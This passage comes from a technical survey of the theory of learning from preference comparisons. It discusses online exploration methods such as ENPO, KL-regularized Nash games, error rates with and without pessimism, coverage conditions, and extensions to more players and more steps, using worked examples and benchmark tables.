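2. chooses an opponent, which they call the enhancer, whose matches with that policy are the most uncertain, meaning that some candidate function disagrees strongly about them while agreeing with the fit on past data;
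3. collects a batch of comparisons between the two policies.

The new pairs are therefore deviations from the current estimate of the equilibrium, chosen where the data constrain the answer least. The learner doesn't need to know the equilibrium beforehand, so this also avoids the circularity of the offline condition.

An eluder coefficient replaces the coverage coefficient in the guarantee. It measures how often a learner that has fitted all the old comparisons can still mispredict new ones. Suppose it is at most 5, there are a million candidate functions, the target loss is 0.05 and the tolerated probability of error is 0.05. The theorem then requires ten rounds of about 1.4 million comparisons each, or 14 million in total. This is of the same order as the 21.5 million that the offline theorem needed with a coverage coefficient of 100, but it doesn't require the coverage assumption. Structure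 is still necessary, because if the win rate of every pair is a separate unknown, the learner can mispredict each new pair, and the eluder coefficient grows with the number of pairs.

Ye and colleagues tested a simplified version on Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, using another language model to label preferences. After three rounds, the model trained online won 17.67 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own. The starting model won 4.63 per cent, and the models trained offline with IPO and DPO won 9.36 and 9.33 per cent respectively.

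This shows that fresh comparisons can help, but it does not isolate the effect of coverage. Only the online run received new labels, so it had more data as well as better-placed data. Neither offline method was pessimistic, so the experiment doesn't compare online collection with the best offline alternative. The practical enhancer samples four responses from the current policy and keeps the winner of a small tournament, without looking for uncertainty. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the current one is at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. The new comparisons therefore lie close to what the model already writes and could reveal little about how it performs against a very different opponent.

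Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO, which repeatedly samples responses from its current policy, obtains preferences between them and updates the policy, can fail. For some KL-regularized game with penalty weight 1/η, the duality gap stays above a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, until the total number of samples reaches about δ exp(η/4)/4. With δ = 0.05, this is about 3,400 samples for a penalty weight of 0.02 and about 900 million for a weight of 0.01.

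The exponential comes from good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. At the equilibrium of a regularized game, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(η × the difference in their win rates against the equilibrium policy). If the reference policy gives a response with probability exp(−η/4), and that response's win rate exceeds that of the others by more than 1/4, the equilibrium puts most of its weight on that response. A learner that samples only from its own policy would need around exp(η/4) samples to draw the response once, and until then its data give no reason to raise the response's probability.

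Their algorithm, ENPO, avoids the exponential factor by choosing an explorer policy in each round to generate responses on which the current policy could still differ most from some alternative policy, given how tightly past samples limit that difference. The explorer resembles Ye and colleagues' enhancer, but ENPO compares policies directly and needs no separate preference model. A second term in the training loss keeps each new policy close to the last. In every round, the version in the theorem compares every past response with fresh samples from the current policy, so 100 rounds take about 26 million preference queries under its schedule.

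Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a version that needs less computation, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Before this training, the model scored 28.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4 on Arena-Hard.

| Step size, relative to default | AlpacaEval 2: INPO | AlpacaEval 2: DENPO | Arena-Hard: INPO | Arena-Hard: DENPO |
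|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

At the default step size, INPO is as good as DENPO or slightly better. DENPO does better at larger steps, and its best setting beats INPO's best by about two points on AlpacaEval 2 and four on Arena-Hard. The two largest steps also used a smaller KL penalty, and the theory predicts that sampling from the current policy will fail when the penalty is small. But a learner that fails to discover good responses should stop improving, whereas INPO at the largest step ended up worse than the untrained model. That suggests unstable training, which the term that keeps policies close together would also prevent, so the results do not separate that term's effect from the explorer's.

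INPO's success at its default penalty weight of 0.0025 also shows that the theorem's worst case is not typical. At that weight, learning the theorem's game would take more than 10⁴¹ samples, yet INPO gained 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 in three rounds. The training labels came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so the experiment does not test cyclic preferences, for which the equilibrium differs most from the highest-scoring response.

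A better test of coverage would give every method the same number of labels and vary only how the methods choose pairs. It would then train a new opponent against each finished policy, because shortfall depends on the worst-case opponent and these benchmarks use fixed opponents.

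## Is pessimism still needed once the data cover the deviations?

In a KL-regularized game, a learner whose data cover the deviations does not need pessimism. It can fit the payoffs, solve the estimated game as if the estimates were exact, and come close to the equilibrium. With n samples, its error shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the pessimistic methods. It still needs the same coverage as those methods, and its advantage disappears when the KL penalty is weak.

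### The KL-regularized game

In the regularized version of a zero-sum game, each player pays for straying from a fixed reference policy π_ref. The max player's payoff is

J(π, π′) = V(π, π′) − (1/η) KL(π, π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π′, π_ref),

where V is the ordinary payoff and KL(π, π_ref) is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. A large η means a weak penalty. Giving a response that π_ref never gives would make the penalty infinite, so both players keep to the responses that the reference policy allows.

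Without the penalty, a best response puts all its weight on the responses with the highest payoff, so a tiny change in the payoffs can switch it from one response to another. With the penalty, the best response is a softmax function of the payoffs:

π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(η f(a)) / Z.

Here f(a) is the average payoff of a against the opponent, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Small changes in f now produce small changes in the policy. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the softmax response to the other's.

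In the earlier preference game, A beats B and C three times in four, and C beats B three times in four. If the reference policy gives each answer one third of the time, the equilibrium policy with η = 1 answers A 39 per cent of the time, C 33 per cent and B 28 per cent. With η = 4, the figures are 58, 25 and 17 per cent. With η = 40, the policy answers A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which is almost the equilibrium of the original game.

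### Solving the estimated game without widths

The algorithm in *Beyond Pessimism* has two steps. The learner first picks, from a class G of candidate payoff functions, the one with the smallest squared error on the observed feedback. It then solves the regularized game with those payoffs and returns the equilibrium pair. If the true payoff function is in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regularized duality gap is at most of order

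(η + η³) · C_uni · log(|G|/δ) / n,

where |G| is the number of candidates and C_uni is a coverage coefficient.

C_uni is defined using the D² divergence, which measures how well the data determine the payoff for a given prompt and pair of responses. D² is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate payoff functions, of their squared disagreement at that point to their average squared disagreement over the data. C_uni is the largest average D² when one player follows the equilibrium policy and the other uses any policy the reference policy allows.

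In the three-answer game with an unrestricted class of preference tables, suppose each of the three comparisons makes up a third of the data. D² is then 3 for every pair of different answers, and 0 for an answer against itself. The deviation with the highest average D² is to always answer B, because the equilibrium policy for η = 4 gives an answer other than B 83 per cent of the time. C_uni is therefore 3 × 0.83, or about 2.5.

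*Beyond Pessimism* describes its theorem as the first guarantee of this kind for regularized games, to its authors' knowledge. But *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a 1/n rate without pessimism for the regularized preference game. That result is stated under single-policy coverage, which seems to contradict the lower bound for two-player games, but the section on coverage below explains why it does not.

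Solving the estimated game exactly can take a lot of computation, so *Beyond Pessimism* also analyses self-play. Both players start at the reference policy and repeatedly shift towards responses that do well against the other's current policy, while the penalty pulls them back towards the reference. After T rounds this adds an error of order η/√T. With the constants in the proof, reducing this error to 0.05 takes about 3.7 million rounds when η = 4.

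### Why the error enters squared

The proof relies on the fact that a player who uses π when the best response is π† loses exactly (1/η) KL(π, π†) in regularized payoff. If the exponents of two softmax policies differ by at most d, their KL divergence is at most d²/2. So if a player misjudges every payoff by at most e, its exponents are off by at most ηe and its loss is at most ηe²/2.

For example, suppose there are only two answers, people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, η = 4 and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. If the learner estimates 65 per cent instead, its loss is about 0.0012. If it estimates 62.5 per cent, the error is half as large and the loss is a quarter as large, about 0.0003. Payoff errors shrink as 1/√n, so the loss, which scales roughly with their square, shrinks as 1/n. Without the penalty, a learner that wrongly concludes B is better loses the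 full margin between the two answers, so its loss can be as large as the error.

In a game, the opponent's policy also comes from the estimates, so the proof has to show that the estimated equilibrium stays near the true one. Let Δ be the table of payoff errors, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the estimated and true equilibrium policies of the two players. The KL penalty makes it costly to move away from equilibrium, which gives

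‖d‖² / (2η) ≤ the effect of Δ on the max player's incentives + its effect on the min player's.

Here ‖d‖ is the total change in probability over both players. Each effect has two parts, one measuring errors against the opponent's true equilibrium policy and the other errors where both players' policies have changed. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the second part is d₁ᵀΔd₂ for one player and −d₁ᵀΔd₂ for the other. These terms cancel, a property known as skew symmetry.

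Only errors on unilateral deviations remain. Let e now be the largest error in the payoff of any response against the opponent's equilibrium policy. The remaining terms are at most e‖d‖, so ‖d‖ ≤ 2ηe. Without the cancellation, the learner would also need accurate payoffs for pairs in which both players deviate, which would require nearly uniform coverage.

Together, the two results bound each player's loss by (2η + 10η³)e². The η³ appears because a shift of 2ηe in one player's policy changes the payoffs that the other player faces, and the softmax multiplies that change by η again. On average, e² is at most C_uni times the squared error of the fitted payoffs on the data, and least squares reduces that error to order log(|G|/δ)/n.

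### What the data must still contain

The proof removes the confidence widths but still assumes unilateral coverage. The earlier pair of three-response games lacks this coverage because the data never compare A with C, and the two games have different equilibria. For η = 4, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25 in game 1 and 0.25, 0.17 and 0.58 in game 2.

Whatever policy π the learner returns, an opponent can play the true equilibrium policy π*, and the exact formula then gives a loss of (1/η) KL(π, π*). No policy can be close to two different equilibrium policies at once. Adding the losses in the two games and choosing the best compromise shows that the loss in at least one of them is no smaller than

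−(1/η) log(sum over a of √(π₁(a) π₂(a))),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two equilibrium policies.

| η | Smallest possible worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.003 |
| 4 | at least 0.017 |
| 40 | at least 0.108 |
| No penalty | 0.125 |

With a strong penalty, the missing comparison adds little to the regularized loss, but only because the penalty forces both equilibrium policies towards the reference. The returned policy may still do badly in the original game.

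Single-policy coverage can be enough in Wu and colleagues' setting because the equilibrium policy of a regularized game gives some probability to every response that the reference policy allows. Data that cover the equilibrium pair therefore cover every deviation, so a dataset without A–C comparisons fails even single-policy coverage. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, every candidate equilibrium policy gives each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times as often as the reference policy does. Two such policies can therefore differ by a factor of at most exp(2η), so data that cover one also cover the others, though less well by up to that factor. This bound is about 7 for η = 1 and about 3,000 for η = 4.

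Like Ye and colleagues' coefficient, C_uni can exaggerate the problem when the data lack a comparison between two responses that the equilibrium policy rarely gives. If the policy gives each of them one time in a thousand, the missing comparison adds at most 0.001 to e. When η = 4, the bound on each player's loss before C_uni is introduced is then about 0.0006.

How often the reference policy picks each arm matters as much as the strength of the penalty. In the earlier bandit example, the data contain 999 pulls of the better arm and a single lucky pull of the worse one. Suppose η = 4 and the learner uses the observed averages directly. If the reference policy picks each arm half the time, the learner picks the worse arm 88 per cent of the time and loses 0.21, while the best regularized policy would pick that arm 27 per cent of the time. If the reference policy picks the arms in the same proportions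 as the data, the learner picks the worse arm less than one per cent of the time and loses about 0.004.

So the penalty protects against thin data only where the reference policy also avoids the actions with little data. With the even reference policy, subtracting confidence widths and raising the bad arm's negative result to 0 cuts the loss from 0.21 to about 0.01. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) make the same distinction in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. A penalty relative to the policy that generated the data keeps the learner near the data, but a penalty relative to another policy does not do so directly.

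Their theorems for a single agent over H steps suggest that pessimism still helps. To guarantee a loss of ε, their method needs a number of plays proportional to η exp(ηH(H + 1)) H⁸/ε without pessimism and ηH⁷/ε with it. For η = 1 and H = 5, the exponential factor is about 10¹³. Both counts are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a method without pessimism needs that many plays.

Nobody appears to have published a lower bound for the offline regularized game. *Beyond Pessimism* calls unilateral coverage necessary, but it cites a theorem by Cui and Du that concerns unregularized games. The calculation above supports the claim for regularized games, though only for one pair of games. It also does not show how the number of records must grow with η and C_uni when coverage holds.

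According to Hao and colleagues, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved matching upper and lower bounds for regularized bandits, using a pessimistic algorithm. A zero-sum game in which the min player has only one response is a bandit, so a lower bound for bandits also applies to zero-sum games in general. It does not apply directly to preference games, because both players in a preference game choose from the same responses.

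### When the penalty is weak

The factor η³ determines whether the 1/n bound is useful in practice. The next table compares the 1/n bound with the pessimistic bound of Ye and colleagues, using the constants in the published proofs, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of 100 for both. The loss in the table is one player's regularized loss.

| Method | Comparisons for a loss of 0.05 | Comparisons for a loss of 0.005 |
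|---|---|---|
| No pessimism, η = 1 | 18 million | 180 million |
| No pessimism, η = 4 | 950 million | 9.5 billion |
| No pessimism, η = 400 | 940 trillion | 9.4 quadrillion |
| Pessimism, any η | 21.5 million | 2.15 billion |

Cutting the guaranteed loss tenfold takes ten times as many comparisons without pessimism and a hundred times as many with it, so the 1/n bound is always better once the loss is small enough. With η = 4, that means losses below about 0.001. The last value of η in the table corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.0025, the default in the INPO experiments described earlier. The constants are probably loose, but even removing a factor of a thousand would not make the 1/n bound useful at that weight.

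Someone who wants an equilibrium of the original game needs a large η, because the penalty shifts the equilibrium. If a policy's regularized loss in a preference game is ℓ, its shortfall in the original game is at most

ℓ + (1/η) log(1/p_min),

where p_min is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it allows. For a shortfall of ε, both terms must be of order ε, so η must grow in proportion to 1/ε. The bound (η + η³)/n then reaches ε only when n is of order 1/ε⁴, assuming that C_uni does not change with η. The pessimistic bound does not contain η, so the penalty can be negligible and n is of order 1/ε².

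With 100 equally likely responses and a target of 0.05, split evenly between the two terms, η has to be about 184. Under the table's settings, this requires about 180 trillion comparisons, while the pessimistic method still needs about 21.5 million. A sharper analysis might remove some of the powers of η. Under the current theory, though, the 1/n rate applies to the regularized game, so pessimism is the better choice for anyone who uses the penalty only to solve the original game.

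### More players

In May 2026 the same approach appeared for games with m players whose interests may not be opposed. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, consider one-step games and fit each player's rewards by least squares. If a learner can compute a Nash equilibrium of the estimated regularized game, the players' total gain from deviating is at most of order

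m η C exp(ηm) log(|G|/δ) / n,

where C is another coverage coefficient and |G| is the size of the reward class.

Skew symmetry can't be used here because the players' gains and losses don't cancel. Chen and Zhang instead use the players' independence. A player's gain from deviating is its best payoff against the others minus its current payoff, and an error in the fitted rewards enters these two payoffs with opposite signs. The player's current policy is already its best response in the estimated game, and the players randomize independently, so both payoffs average the error over the same joint actions. The errors therefore cancel except for squared terms.

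Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so Chen and Zhang also give an algorithm in which each player repeatedly adjusts its own policy. The average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which a mediator coordinates the players. Averaging makes the players' actions depend on each other, so the cancellation fails and the error after T rounds is of order 1/√n + 1/T, ignoring other factors.

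The coverage condition requires the data to cover every policy combination in which one player uses any policy and the others follow their reference policies. The learner knows the reference policies, so the condition does not refer to the unknown equilibrium. Covering these combinations is enough because the others' equilibrium policies are within a factor of exp(η) of their reference policies. With ten players, the resulting factor exp(ηm) is about 22,000 for η = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for η = 4.

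The new condition removes the circularity, but it does not make coverage easier for a language model. The deviating player can still give any response, so the coefficient is again at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10⁴⁵ for ten-token answers.

### More steps

Chen and colleagues study two-player zero-sum Markov games with H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, as Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration does, but it fits one table of values per step and solves the regularized game without subtracting or adding widths. They state that under unilateral coverage the duality gap is at most of order

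(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) C_uni log(|Q|/δ) / n,

where |Q| is the number of candidate value functions.

The theorem has a side condition that undermines it. It requires

η ≤ 1 / (4H² (1 + (1/η) log(1/α))),

where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. Multiplying out gives η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²). If the reference policy has two possible actions in even one state, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, while the right side is never more than 0.25. As printed, the condition holds only if the reference policy is completely deterministic. Then the penalty allows only one policy and there is nothing to learn.

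The log(1/α) term may be removable. It comes from a bound on the size of the regularized values, and Chen and Zhang show that in their one-step games, best-response values stay between 0 and 1 for every α. But even without that term, the condition would require η ≤ 1/(4H²). Equilibrium payoffs over H steps differ by at most H, so the odds between any two actions could differ from the reference policy's odds by a factor of at most exp(1/(4H)). With ten steps, this factor is about 1.025, so the equilibrium policy would be almost the same as the reference policy.
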